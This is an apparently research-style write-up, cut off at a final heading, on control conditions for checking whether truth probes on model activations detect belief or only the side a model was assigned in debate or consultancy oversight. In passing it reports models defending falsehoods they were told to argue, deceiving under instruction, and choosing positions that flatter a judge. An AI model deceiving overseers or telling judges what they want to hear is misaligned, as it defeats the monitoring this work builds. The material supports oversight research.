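# Control conditions for separating an assigned side from belief when probing language models

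## Assigned sides, beliefs and truth probes

Debate and consultancy are protocols for supervising an AI system that knows more than whoever is checking its work. In debate, two language models defend opposing answers to a question before a judge who knows less than they do. In consultancy, a single model defends one answer, right or wrong, before such a judge. Researchers usually assign the answers, so a model often defends one it would not give if a user simply asked the question. Truth probes are simple classifiers trained to sort true statements from false ones using the numbers a model computes internally as it processes each statement. Applied to a model in mid-argument, a probe could in principle show whether the model believes its own case. But it might only detect which side the model is on, and researchers use control conditions to tell these possibilities apart.

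Suppose a researcher asks a model "Is Toronto in Canada or in the United States?" and tells it to defend "the United States". The assigned side is the United States. The ground truth is Canada, the answer the dataset marks as correct. The model's default belief is the answer it gives consistently when nobody supplies a side, a character or an incentive, and here that is presumably also Canada. "Belief" is shorthand for that behaviour, not a claim about minds. The text the model writes is separate from all three, since it may argue for the United States, hedge or concede the point.

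A model's default belief usually matches the ground truth on easy questions but often differs from it on harder ones. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) compared the direct answers of their debater model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, with the ground truth in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*. The model picked the correct answer for 88% of questions about a supplied article, 84% of questions without an article and 71% of questions that involved images. On the questions it got wrong, a researcher who assigns the model the "wrong" answer is asking it to defend what it would have said anyway, so it is a mistake to label that transcript as a lie.

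Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) point out in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* that a debater arguing for the correct answer may not believe it either. They recorded four models' views on moral and opinion questions before any debate began, and found that the models persuaded the judge more often when the side they argued agreed with those views. Whether a debater's side matches its beliefs therefore affects how the debate goes, but the usual dataset labels don't include this information.

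The text can also drift from the assigned side. A year later, in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, the same group (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) required debaters to keep to one coherent line of reasoning throughout. They worried that models fine-tuned to be truthful would otherwise exploit ambiguities in the wording and converge on a shared position.

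### How researchers assign the sides

Irving and colleagues proposed debate in 2018. Much later work builds on the set-up in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024). It used questions about science-fiction stories from QuALITY, a reading-comprehension dataset. The stories have a median length of about 7,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). Each question came with two answers, the correct one and the most tempting wrong one. The debaters could read the story but the judge could not, and this gap in information stands in for a gap in ability.

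At the start of a round, the two debaters receive nearly identical prompts containing the rules, the answer each has to defend and the transcript so far. Each may first think in a scratchpad that neither the opponent nor the judge sees. Each then writes up to 150 words, and may quote the story using a tool that marks a quotation as verified if it matches the text. The debaters write simultaneously, so neither can reply to the other's argument until the next round. After three rounds, the judge reads the transcript and picks an answer. Consultancy follows the same pattern, but with a single model that gets 300 words a turn and a judge who asks it questions. Khan and colleagues ran every consultancy for both answers, so the consultant defended the wrong one half the time.

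Human judges reached 88% accuracy with debate, 78% with consultancy and 60% with no expert to help them; language-model judges reached 76%, 54% and 48%. These figures measure how useful the protocols are to a judge. The design also happens to make debate and consultancy transcripts good for testing probes, because the researchers assign both answers to every question equally often, so the assigned side doesn't predict which answer is correct. In this respect the transcripts are much better than most of the data on which researchers have trained probes.

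The even split goes back to *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), which introduced consultancy as a baseline for debates between people, most of them students from New York University's debate team. The paper presents consultancy as a worst-case version of reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's outputs and the model learns to produce what they rate highly. If raters can't tell true answers from false ones, this training rewards answers that merely sound true. Making the consultant argue for the wrong answer half the time exposes a kind of dishonesty that the training might otherwise produce unnoticed.

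A model can also choose its own side. *Open consultancy*, a 2024 post by Roger, describes two ways of training an untrusted expert. In regular consultancy, the trainer picks a side at random, the expert justifies it, and a non-expert estimates how likely that side is to be correct. This estimate is the expert's reward. In open consultancy, the expert picks the side before justifying it, and after training its pick is used as the answer. Roger argues that if true answers are easier to defend convincingly than false ones, the reward pushes even a scheming expert towards the truth. In the comments, a researcher from the debate experiments defends the 50/50 split as a way to measure what a protocol adds. Without it, a judge who knows that a model is right 90% of the time can score 90% by deferring to the model, without supervising anything.

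Kenton and colleagues tested open versions of both protocols using transcripts they already had. For open consultancy, they kept the transcripts in which the assigned answer matched the model's direct answer to the question. For open debate, they treated the debater whose assigned answer matched as the one that had "chosen". This is reasonable for studying judges. Worryingly, judges found the consultant about equally convincing whether it had chosen correctly or not, though they caught wrong choices much more often in open debate. But these transcripts are unsuitable as a condition without an assigned side, because every one of them began with a prompt that assigned an answer, and the activations would carry whatever trace that instruction leaves.

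Even when a model can freely choose its side, it may not argue for what it believes. In 2025 experiments, Carro and colleagues described to each model a judge whose outlook conflicted with the model's recorded view, then let the model choose a position. The models tended to choose the position that suited the judge.

### Activations and linear probes

A language model processes text one token at a time through a stack of layers. After each layer, every token has a list of typically thousands of numbers, which the next layer takes as input. This list is called an activation, or hidden state. The running list to which successive layers add their results is called the residual stream. A 20-token sentence in an 80-layer model yields 1,600 activations, so a researcher must first choose which layer and token to probe.

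The choice of token matters because a model's activation at one token can draw only on that token and the ones before it. In "Toronto is in the United States.", the activation at the full stop can draw on the whole claim, but the activation at "Toronto" cannot. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) ran an experiment to find which activations to use. They gave a model the false statement "The city of Chicago is in Canada" and asked it to continue with TRUE or FALSE. They then replaced one activation at a time with the corresponding activation from the same sentence about Toronto, and measured how far the model's answer shifted towards TRUE. Replacements had an effect in three places: at the city's name, at the end of the statement (its last word and the full stop), and at the end of the prompt, where the model is about to answer. They thought the activations at the end of the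 statement were most likely to hold its truth value, and used layer 15 for the 13-billion-parameter version of LLaMA-2.

A 150-word debate speech has no equally obvious place to read activations. It makes many claims, some of them true even when the speech defends a false answer, and the disputed answer may appear far from the end. Researchers have read activations at the last token of a statement, at the marker that closes a model's turn, or across all the tokens of a reply. Probes that read activations at different positions may give different results on the same speech.

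Alain and Bengio described linear classifier probes in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016), as a tool for studying what the intermediate layers of a neural network contribute. A linear truth probe computes a score from an activation **h**:

z = **w** · **h** + b

Here **w** is a list of weights as long as **h**. The probe multiplies the two lists entry by entry, adds up the products, and adds a constant b. A sigmoid function then turns the score into a number between 0 and 1:

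p = σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

A score of 0 gives 0.5, a score of 2 gives about 0.88, and a score of −2 gives about 0.12. Geometrically, **w** is an arrow in the space of possible activations, and the score measures how far an activation lies along it. When **w** comes from true and false statements, researchers call it a truth direction.

There are two common ways of finding **w**. In logistic regression, the researcher labels each training statement y = 1 if it is true and y = 0 if it is false, and searches for the **w** and b that minimise

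−Σ [ y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p) ],

a sum that grows quickly when the probe is confident and wrong. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, fitted their probes this way on 800 true and 800 false statements, with a penalty on large weights. The difference-in-means method needs no search at all. It averages the activations of the true statements, averages those of the false ones, and subtracts:

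**w** = **μ**⁺ − **μ**⁻

With the data centred around zero, b drops out.

Logistic regression and the difference in means can classify equally well and still find different directions. Suppose the model represents another feature, such as statement length, along a direction that partly overlaps with the truth direction. Logistic regression will tilt **w** away from the overlap to keep the two classes apart. The tilted **w** separates the classes well but is a poorer estimate of the truth direction. Marks and Tegmark preferred the difference in means for this reason. For new data of the same kind as the training data, they added a correction using the covariance matrix, which records how the entries of the activations vary together. This correction adjusts the dividing line but not the estimated direction.

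Much of this work uses contrast pairs, which complete the same question with each of its two possible answers, such as "Toronto is in Canada" and "Toronto is in the United States". *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns et al., 2022) introduced contrast-consistent search, which uses these pairs to look for a direction in the model's activations without truth labels. Comparing the two sentences removes most of what depends on the topic, since both are about Toronto, but it doesn't remove the effect of the assigned side. If a model is told to argue that Toronto is in the United States, one sentence is true and the other is the one it was assigned to defend. The margin, which is the true answer's score minus the false answer's, then reflects both truth and the assigned side.

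### The evidence for a truth direction

Marks and Tegmark made the most careful early argument that such a direction exists. In 2023, working with the now long superseded LLaMA-2 models, they wrote sets of plain statements about cities, Spanish vocabulary and the sizes of numbers, along with negations, and tested whether a probe trained on one set worked on another. Probes trained only on statements like "sixty-one is larger than fifty-four" and their "smaller than" counterparts classified the Spanish vocabulary statements with more than 95% accuracy in the two larger models. The number and vocabulary statements seem to have nothing in common except being true or false.

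They also tested the most obvious alternative explanation, that the probe detects probable text. For ordinary statements about cities, truth and the probability that the model gives the sentence correlate at 0.85. For negated statements the correlation is −0.63, because the model still gives "France" the highest probability of any country after "The city of Paris is not in". Probes trained on probable and improbable text did worse than chance on datasets where truth and probability diverge.

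In their last test, which was causal, Marks and Tegmark added the direction to the activations of false statements about Spanish words and measured how far the model moved towards labelling them TRUE. A score of 0 means no effect, and 1 means the model labelled them TRUE as confidently as it does true statements. In the 13-billion-parameter model, the difference-in-means direction from city statements and their negations scored 0.85, and 0.97 in the reverse test, where they subtracted it from true statements. The logistic-regression direction from the same data scored 0.33 and 0.52. However, a difference-in-means direction taken from merely probable and improbable text scored 0.70 and 0.54, and Marks and Tegmark could not explain why.

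*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) suggests why truth directions may arise. In its training data, true statements tended to appear alongside other true statements, and false ones alongside false ones, so a model that can tell which sort of text it is in will predict the rest better. A one-layer model trained on such data first memorised individual facts and then, over a longer period, learned to separate true from false linearly. If large models acquire their truth directions in the same way, those directions initially develop because they help predict what else a text will assert, which makes them worryingly similar to a feature that represents the speaker.

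### The confound

Marks and Tegmark limited their claim to simple factual statements and expressly excluded compliance with instructions. In their example, a prompt asks for an incorrect answer and the model replies "Paris is in Egypt", which is false but follows the prompt. This fairly describes a debater assigned the wrong side, but their evidence does not show how a truth direction behaves in that case.

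In ordinary training data, nobody asks the model to defend a falsehood. The true statement is also the one the model would itself produce, and the one its usual role as a helpful assistant endorses. A probe fitted on such data may have learned any of three things, and on the Toronto question they separate only once a researcher assigns the wrong side:

| What the probe has learned | Higher-scoring answer with no side assigned | Higher-scoring answer when the model must defend "the United States" |
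|---|---|---|
| "true" | Canada | Canada |
| "what I am about to say" | Canada | United States |
| "what my role endorses" | Canada | United States |

What the model's role endorses differs from what the model is about to write when its words depart from that role. For example, when a model playing a consultant concedes, its role still endorses the United States even though the model is about to write "Canada".

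A little algebra shows why more data of the same kind won't help. Suppose, as a simplification, that truth adds an arrow **u** to the activation of a true statement and subtracts it from a false one. Suppose the side does the same with an arrow **v**, adding it for the statement the model is arguing for and subtracting it for the opposing one. In training data where the model only ever asserts what is true, the two always come together, so the difference in means is **w** = 2(**u** + **v**). On fresh data of that sort the probe works beautifully. Now take the true answer when the model is arguing against it. Its activation is **u** − **v**, and its score is

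2(**u** + **v**) · (**u** − **v**) = 2(|**u**|² − |**v**|²).

The probe gets the answer right only if truth affects the activations more than the assigned side does. High accuracy on ordinary held-out statements doesn't show which effect is larger. Logistic regression doesn't solve this problem either, because the training labels fit truth and the assigned side equally well.

Many lie-detection probes have a more obvious form of the same fault. Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, point out that several were trained on datasets where the label can be predicted from the opening instruction alone, which tells the model to be honest or to deceive. To test what existing probes had learned, they gave the model small tasks in which the correct answer broke a formatting instruction and the wrong answer followed it. A probe trained on plain true and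 false statements, in the manner of Marks and Tegmark, scored 0.07 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, meaning it ranked the wrong answer above the right one in about 93% of comparisons. The probe had evidently learned to detect compliance with the instruction to a considerable degree, along with whatever it had learned about truth.

Other results are kinder to probes. Sturgeon and colleagues prompted models to play historical figures and found that the models' statements changed a great deal while the probe's readings of what is true changed rather little. Neither experiment had a model argue for an assigned answer against an opponent or a questioning judge, so neither settles what a probe picks up in a debate. Both do show that the answer can go either way depending on the probe and the prompt, which is why a researcher has to test it each time. The main controls are these:

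- With a neutral baseline, the researcher gives the model a matching prompt that assigns no side, and records what it answers and how the probe scores each answer.
- In a side swap, the researcher runs the same question twice, assigning each answer in turn, and checks whether the higher score moves with the assignment.
- On disagreement cases, where the assigned side and the ground truth differ, the researcher measures how much of the score comes from an answer being true and how much from the model arguing for it.
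- With a distractor opinion, the researcher inserts a third party's view into the prompt, varies it independently of the truth, and sees whether that alone moves the probe.
- With a persona whose views contradict the facts, the researcher compares the scores of falsehoods the character would accept with those of falsehoods it would reject.
- With decorrelated training data, the researcher includes examples in which the instruction demands the false answer, so that obedience no longer predicts the label.

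## Baselines with no side assigned

Suppose a model is assigned to argue that Toronto is in the United States, and a probe scores "Toronto is in the United States" above "Toronto is in Canada". The assignment may have caused this ranking, but the model might also place Toronto in the United States without it, or the probe might rank these two statements wrongly whatever the prompt. To rule out the last two explanations, a researcher needs to record the model's answer and the probe's scores for the same two statements when no side is assigned.

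The baseline needs both the model's answer and the probe's margin with no side assigned. If the model reliably answers "Canada" but the margin is negative, the probe fails on this question, and a negative margin during a debate is not evidence about the assigned side. If the margin is positive but the model keeps answering "the United States", the probe may be tracking the facts, or how often they appear in training text, rather than what the model would tell a user.

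### The model's default answer

Von Klinski and colleagues measure a model's default belief by giving it the system prompt "You are a helpful assistant." (the opening instruction that sets a chat model's role), asking the question and sampling five responses at temperature 1. Temperature controls how random the sampling is. At 0 the model always takes its likeliest next token, so a model that leans 55 to 45 towards "yes" looks as settled as one that is certain. At 1 it draws tokens according to its own probabilities, so repeated samples show its uncertainty.

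They then discard every question on which the assistant's default answer disagrees with the ground truth. On the remaining questions, they count any later response that contradicts the default answer as a lie, even if it suits the character the model is playing.

Five samples make a coarse test. If a model answers correctly with probability p, all five samples are correct with probability p⁵, which is 33% for p = 0.8 and 77% for p = 0.95. Even a rule requiring all five to be correct therefore accepts some weakly held beliefs and rejects some fairly firm ones. The procedure also assumes that the assistant has no reason of its own to mislead. If a model consistently hid something from ordinary users, the five samples would record its false answers as its default belief.

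The filter excludes questions on which the model wavers or is consistently wrong. Von Klinski and colleagues selected more strictly for their own dataset, keeping a question only if three different models all answered it correctly as the assistant and incorrectly in character. Checking by hand and balancing the yes and no answers then reduced the set from 1,630 questions to 1,486. This selection suits their purpose of testing whether probes recover knowledge that a model demonstrably has.

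On the questions that survive filtering, the model's default belief matches the ground truth, so researchers can't use them to tell a probe that follows the model's belief from one that follows the facts. Some of the discarded questions would separate the two. If a model repeats a popular misconception in all five samples, a probe for belief should score the misconception above the truth. Researchers could keep such questions as a separate set, labelled by the model's answer.

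The filter also skews an experiment towards easy questions, whereas debate is meant for hard ones. It would remove 12% of the questions about an article and 29% of those with images if applied to the direct answers that Kenton and colleagues collected.

For debate and consultancy, the baseline prompt must also contain whatever the debater or consultant could read. A model asked about a science-fiction story it hasn't seen can only guess, and that guess isn't the belief it will hold once it has read the story. By the third round, a debater has also read two rounds of its opponent's arguments, which may have changed its answer. A researcher who probes a third-round speech should therefore ask the question again with the transcript so far included and the assigned side left out.

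### Beliefs on questions without a correct answer

Subjective questions have no ground truth, so agreement with it can't serve as a filter. Carro and colleagues' 2025 study of debaters' prior beliefs began with 300 such questions: 50 moral dilemmas from the MoCa dataset, 200 scenarios from MoralChoice, and 50 contentious questions from BeRDS, such as whether artificial general intelligence threatens humanity. In one scenario, the model is a scientist who realises that the military will probably use its creation for mass destruction, and it has to say whether it keeps working on the project. The researchers instructed the model to take a clear stance in at most 50 words and not to stay neutral.

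o3, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash each answered every question five times, and each model's most frequent answer was recorded as its belief. The questions were then paraphrased and asked again. If any of the four models changed its stance, the question was dropped for all of them, which left 145 of the 300 questions.

They also measured how much the answers varied when the wording stayed the same. For this they asked each question six times and calculated the entropy of the answers,

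H = −Σ p log p,

where p is the share of answers in each of three categories: the two stances, and refusals to take one. H is 0 if all six answers agree and log 3, about 1.10, if they divide evenly. Five answers against one gives 0.45. The averages ran from 0.011 for Claude Sonnet 4 to 0.021 for o3. For comparison, a model that broke ranks once on every fortieth question and never otherwise would average about 0.011. The most divided case was a question on which o3 reached 1.01, which corresponds to a split of three, two and one.

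A model can therefore answer one wording very consistently and still give a different answer when the question is rephrased. Repeated sampling of a single prompt, as in von Klinski and colleagues' procedure, can't detect this. The loss of 155 questions overstates how often any one model was inconsistent, since a question was removed if just one of the four models was, but it is still a strong argument for adding a paraphrase check to the five samples.

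Carro and colleagues call their belief measure "relatively weak". One reason for caution is that the models weren't allowed to answer neutrally, which can produce a stance where a model would otherwise have none. But there is some evidence that the recorded stances are meaningful. The researchers told each model that it was a debater or a consultant, gave it no information about the judge, and asked which stance it would like to defend. The models rarely departed from the stance they had recorded earlier. So merely casting a model as a debater doesn't seem to change its default answer much, at least on questions that have already passed a paraphrase check.

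Their finding that models persuade better when they argue for what they believe is harder to interpret. The judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, tended to pick the same stance on a question whoever was arguing. On average, 84.5% of its verdicts on a question agreed in simultaneous debates and 77.7% in consultancies. Carro and colleagues take this as a sign that the judge's prior beliefs mattered a good deal. If the debaters mostly share those beliefs, a debater arguing for what it believes is usually also arguing for what the judge believes, and that alone could produce the advantage.

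Models also write differently when they argue against their beliefs. When GPT-5-chat compared pairs of arguments by the same model on the same question, it rated those that went against that model's recorded belief as clearer, more relevant and better supported. A probe that separates arguments that match a model's belief from those that don't may therefore be detecting only how they are written.

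### Prompts that assign no side

The second baseline is a probe reading, and here the choice of prompt matters more. Three sorts of prompt assign no side, and they remove different confounds:

| Baseline prompt | Confound it removes | What still differs from the argued condition |
|---|---|---|
| Empty: the statement alone | The statement's own topic, wording and familiarity | Length, chat format, instructions, role and assigned side |
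| Matched: the same format and length, with neutral instructions | Extra text, chat format and having a task at all | Role and assigned side |
| Role without a side: the debate rules and both answers, but no assignment | Being in a debate | Assigned side |

An empty prompt tests whether the probe can rank these statements at all. If it can't, there is no point in going further. A change between the empty prompt and a debate prompt shouldn't count as an effect of the assigned side, because any of the differences in the last column could have caused it.

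A matched prompt controls for the effects of the experimental setup. Sturgeon and colleagues found that the setup alone can make a probe fail. They trained probes on plain text and tested them on held-out statements in a chat format, with no character involved. At layer 56 of Llama 3.3 70B, the probe ranked a true statement above a false one 92% of the time (an AUROC of 0.92, where chance is 0.5). At layers 24 to 30, it fell to chance. If they had chosen one of those layers, a plain-text baseline would have looked fine, and every later failure would have looked like an effect of the character. They also controlled for content by replacing the biographical facts that evoke a character with neutral facts of the same length.

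Giving the model a debater role but no side comes closest to isolating the effect of the assigned side, but this baseline is also the hardest to set up. Without an assigned answer, the model may pick one, presumably the one it believes by default, and argue for it. Researchers can address this by reading the activations on both statements before the model writes anything. They can also ask the model to make the case for each answer, although that is a different task. With enough computing time, they can run all three baselines and see at which step the probe's scores change.

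### What a neutral instruction does to a probe

Asking a model whether a statement is correct can affect a truth probe, even though the question assigns no side. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) found this in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* by comparing a statement on its own with the same statement preceded by "Is the following correct?" and followed by "Answer:". The statements covered city locations, counts of cities in a country, and arithmetic. The main results come from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with checks on three other small models.

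For each prompt and layer they trained a separate probe, and compared the resulting directions by cosine similarity:

cos(**w**₁, **w**₂) = **w**₁ · **w**₂ / (|**w**₁| |**w**₂|)

The similarity between the two directions is 1 if they coincide and 0 if they are at right angles. For simple statements about cities, the directions trained with and without the question were nearly at right angles. But directions trained under differently worded questions were close together.

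Two perpendicular directions can both separate true from false, because an activation with 4,096 entries can represent truth in more than one way. A more practical test is whether a probe trained under one prompt works under the other. Probes trained without the question were somewhat less accurate on arithmetic under the other prompt. On simple facts and negations their accuracy dropped sharply at particular layers, and on counting tasks it was much lower throughout.

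Training with the question also helped. A probe trained without it on sums with two operations transferred poorly to facts about cities, while the same kind of probe trained with it reached an average AUROC of 0.96. In the Gemma models, the improvement appeared mainly in probes trained on counting.

As a control, Poulis and colleagues then replaced the question with text of the same length that asked for no judgement, either four random words or the instruction "Read the following sentence." The directions still moved away from those of the empty prompt, though less far than with the question, and transfer between tasks stayed roughly as it had been with no prompt. Some of the change in geometry therefore comes from adding any text at all. The better transfer seems to require a request for a judgement.

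When Poulis and colleagues kept the question but removed the word "Answer" from the end, the directions again lay close to those of the empty prompt. Replacing the final colon with a full stop made almost no difference. So the question alone wasn't enough to rotate the direction; the cue to answer also had to be present. Plausibly, the activation after such a cue reflects the answer the model is about to give, whereas the activation at the end of the statement reflects the statement. Marks and Tegmark's replacement experiment also found effects in both places. The distinction doesn't matter in Poulis and colleagues' data, because a model that knows the facts would give the true answer anyway. In a debate it could change the result, so a baseline must end the same way as the argued prompt, and its activation must come from the corresponding token.

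In their results, probe accuracy depended on both layer and task difficulty. At layers 4 to 10, a probe trained on statements like "The city of Paris is in France" almost always ranked false negated statements above true ones. It ranked them correctly only in the middle layers. When the task was to count how many of five listed cities are in a given country, a probe trained on that task reached an AUROC of only about 0.8, and one trained on the two-city version reached 0.57. Questions about a 7,000-token story may well be harder than that. If a probe is near chance before anyone assigns a side, the assignment can't lower its accuracy much, so finding no effect would be uninformative.

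### Neutral, truthful and deceptive instructions

A researcher might also worry that a neutral prompt is too vague, and that the proper reference is a model under orders to be honest. Long, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, compared the two, along with a third prompt that ordered deception. The neutral prompt introduced the model as an AI assistant and asked it to assess a statement using only "True" or "False". The truthful prompt called it honest, required it to be truthful and asked for a correct assessment. The deceptive prompt turned each of these around. On simple affirmative statements, the models' outputs matched the ground truth at these rates:

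| Model | Neutral | Truthful | Deceptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97% | 97% | 10% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 98% | 99% | 60% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 98% | 98% | 16% |
| Mistral-7B | 96% | 96% | 92% |

The instruction to be honest hardly changed these answers. It mattered more on some harder material. The larger Llama model rose from 89% to 94% on CounterFact, a set of less uniform factual statements, and the smallest Gemma model fell from 78% to 61% on statements joined by "and". Researchers should also check outputs when the prompt assigns a side. As the last column shows, Mistral-7B still answered correctly most of the time when told to deceive, so labelling its responses as lies because of the prompt would have been wrong about nine times in ten.

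Long and colleagues also compared the models' internal states using sparse autoencoders, which break an activation into many features, only a few of which are active at once. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the average features under the neutral and truthful prompts had a cosine similarity above 0.95 at every layer. More than 80% of the features active under either prompt were active under both. The deceptive prompt produced a much larger shift, which began abruptly between layers 10 and 16.

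This supports using a plain neutral prompt, but less strongly than it appears to. A cosine similarity of 0.95 between averages still leaves an angle of about 18 degrees, and truth may take up only a small part of an activation. In Poulis and colleagues' data, the truth direction accounted for 17% of the variance for simple city statements and about 1% for single sums. Two prompts can therefore produce almost identical average activations and still differ along the truth direction. A researcher has to apply the probe under both prompts to check whether they do.

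Long and colleagues also trained probes, which could predict the model's "True" or "False" output from its activations under all three prompts. They concluded that the model's factual signal persists when the model is told to deceive. However, they fitted a separate probe for each prompt, using the model's instructed output as the label. If the model reverses every answer as instructed, the labels are the opposite of the truth, and a newly fitted probe can learn them as easily as the original labels. A better test would be to fit the probe under the neutral prompt, freeze it and apply it to the deceptive one.

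### Whether the default assistant is itself a persona

Developers train the assistant's character into a model after it has learned to imitate all sorts of writers, though all these baselines treat the assistant as what remains when the model has no assigned part. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) links this default persona to a direction in activation space that appears to encode properties of the assistant and of the character types it draws on. Deliberate prompting can push a model away from the assistant end of this direction, and some ordinary conversations make it drift.

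If the assistant is a persona, the model is still playing a role when the prompt assigns no side. Comparing a neutral prompt with a debate prompt then means comparing two roles, and the experiment can't establish that the neutral one reveals the model's belief. A neutral prompt also can't distinguish a probe for truth from a probe for what the role endorses when the role endorses the true answer.

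Von Klinski and colleagues accept this and define lying relative to the assistant's beliefs, because a user who reads a falsehood is exposed to the same content whatever led the model to write it. This definition seems good enough for supervising debaters. An overseer mostly wants to know whether a debater is defending something that the same model would deny if asked plainly, and that question makes sense even if the assistant is one character among many.

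Researchers have reason to try more than one neutral prompt. If the assistant prompt, a chat with no system prompt and a plain-text question all yield "Canada", the choice between them hardly matters. It is more likely to matter for Carro and colleagues' questions, because a trained assistant tends to avoid taking sides on moral matters. Their prompt had to forbid this before they could record a stance. Possible drift is also a reason to repeat the baseline late in a long debate.

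### Putting scores on a common scale

Even a probe that ranks statements correctly under two prompts may give them quite different raw scores. Sturgeon and colleagues found that chat formatting shifts all the scores up or down together, so that a raw score of 1 can mean one thing in plain text and another in a chat. When they compared differently trained versions of a model, they put the scores on a common scale using reference statements whose truth is known:

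calibrated score = (score − mean of false) / (mean of true − mean of false)

Raw scores can be rescaled so that an average false reference statement scores 0 and an average true one scores 1. Suppose that under a neutral prompt the false reference statements average −2 and the true ones average 3. A statement with a raw score of 1 then has a rescaled score of (1 + 2) / (3 + 2) = 0.6.

Now suppose that a debate prompt raises every reference score by 4, so the means become 2 and 7, and the same statement scores 3. Its calibrated score falls from 0.6 to (3 − 2) / (7 − 2) = 0.2, so it has fallen relative to other statements under the same prompt, even though its raw score has risen from 1 to 3. The raw score alone would suggest that the model finds the statement more credible in the debate.

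The margin avoids part of this problem, because subtracting one score from the other removes any constant added to both. The margin still changes if a prompt stretches or compresses the scale, but dividing it by the gap between the true and false means corrects for this.

To calibrate across prompts this way, a researcher has to place the reference statements under each prompt being compared. These statements should be unrelated to the disputed question. If they included the disputed answers, the assigned side would affect the means, and calibration would remove some of the effect the researcher was trying to measure. A calibrated score of 0.6 means that a statement lies three-fifths of the way from the average for false reference statements to the average for true ones. Scores can fall below 0 or above 1, so they aren't probabilities.

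Calibration can't fix a probe that no longer separates true statements from false ones. If the mean scores for true and false reference statements under a debate prompt are 1.1 and 1.0, a raw change of 0.05 becomes a calibrated change of 0.5, most of which may be noise. If the true mean falls below the false one, the calibrated scale reverses. The AUROC on the reference statements and the gap between the two means reveal both problems, so researchers should report them for every prompt alongside the calibrated scores.

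## Swapping the assigned side

Once a probe scores "Toronto is in Canada" above "Toronto is in the United States" with no side assigned, a researcher can tell the model to defend each answer in turn and see whether the ranking changes. If the probe always ranks the assigned answer higher, it can't detect a debater that argues against its own belief, because every debater will seem to believe the side it was assigned.

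### The procedure

A side swap on one question takes six steps:

1. Choose a question on which the model's default answer is stable and the probe's margin is positive under a neutral prompt.
2. Write one prompt with a gap for the assigned answer, and fill the gap with "Canada" in one copy and "the United States" in the other.
3. Keep everything else the same in both copies: the rules, the evidence the model can read, the chat format and the order in which the prompt lists the two answers.
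4. Append a test statement to each copy, "Toronto is in Canada." in one run and "Toronto is in the United States." in another.
5. Score each statement with the same frozen probe, at the same layer and the same token, such as the full stop.
6. Calculate the margin for each assignment, and compare both margins with the neutral one.

These invented margins show four patterns that might result:

| Pattern | No side | Defends Canada | Defends the United States |
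|---|---|---|---|
| The assignment has no effect | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| The assignment moves the margin but doesn't reverse it | 4 | 6 | 2 |
| The ranking follows the assignment | 4 | 9 | −1 |
| The debate prompt weakens the probe on either side | 4 | 1 | 1 |

All four probes rank Canada first when the model defends Canada, so a researcher learns very little from accuracy in that run. The run in which the model defends the United States isn't enough on its own either. The margins of 2 and 1 look similar, but the assignment lowers the first and the debate prompt lowers the second. A researcher needs both runs and the baseline to see this difference.

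The researcher then repeats the swap over many questions, listing the true answer first in half of them. Otherwise a probe that favours the first answer in the prompt could appear to favour the true one.

*How LLMs Are Persuaded* (2026) contains a good template for matched prompts, although it is about users trying to persuade a model, not assigned sides. Its two prompts share the system message, question, answer choices and final instruction. In one, the user claims to have no preferred answer, and in the other, the user argues for one. The user's statement comes before the answer choices, so both prompts end in the same words. A side swap allows an even closer match, since both versions assign an answer and only a few words need to differ.

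Existing consultancy prompts need little adapting. The system prompt that Carro and colleagues used in 2026 specifies that the consultant will see two opposing statements and must argue for one of them, but it doesn't specify which one. A researcher can therefore swap the assigned side by changing only the message that assigns the statement.

### Swapping sides and swapping order

Khan and colleagues ran the judge on each debate twice, reversing the order of the debaters the second time, because language-model judges can favour an argument for its position in the transcript. The debaters have finished writing before the judge runs, so this swap does not affect what a probe would find in their activations.

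They also had their debaters swap answers when calculating each debater's win rate, because some answers are easier to defend than others. They used this side swap to compare the debaters' persuasiveness and didn't look at activations.

Swapping sides can also change the order in which a debater reads the arguments. Khan and colleagues gave each debater a transcript with its own arguments first. From the second round on, a debater defending Canada therefore reads the case for Canada first, and after the swap it reads the case for the United States first. If the margin changes, either the side or the order could be responsible. A researcher could run some debates with the case for Canada always first, whoever wrote it, and check whether the result holds.

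### Where to read the probe

The simplest way to probe a debating model is to score the words of its speech. But Carro and colleagues found differences in writing between arguments for and against a model's recorded views, and the probe may respond to those differences. If the probe scores a fixed test statement instead, the scored words are the same whichever side the model defends, so any difference in score must come from what precedes them.

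If the model has already given a speech, that speech is still in the context when the test statements are scored. To separate the effect of the assignment from that of the speech, a researcher can score the statements after the assignment but before the model has written anything, and again after each round. If the margin has already reversed at the first scoring, the model's own speech did not cause the reversal.

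Researchers can also pose the test as a question and read the activation either just before the answer or at the answer itself. Long and colleagues used the last token before the model answers "True" or "False", where the activation may mostly reflect the coming answer. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, supplied the answer themselves and read the activation at the word "Yes" or "No". This lets a researcher score both answers to the same question, including the one the model would not have chosen.

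In *Silent Dissent*, Ni and Zou (2026) tried to recover a model's own answer at the place where it stated a different one. A coordinator told the model which multiple-choice letter to report, regardless of its own answer. At a layer they chose in advance, their method ranked the model's own letter first in none of 1,000 cases. Other layers may have held it, but a debater's stated answer is a poor place to look for its private one.

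### Probes trained on the arguments themselves

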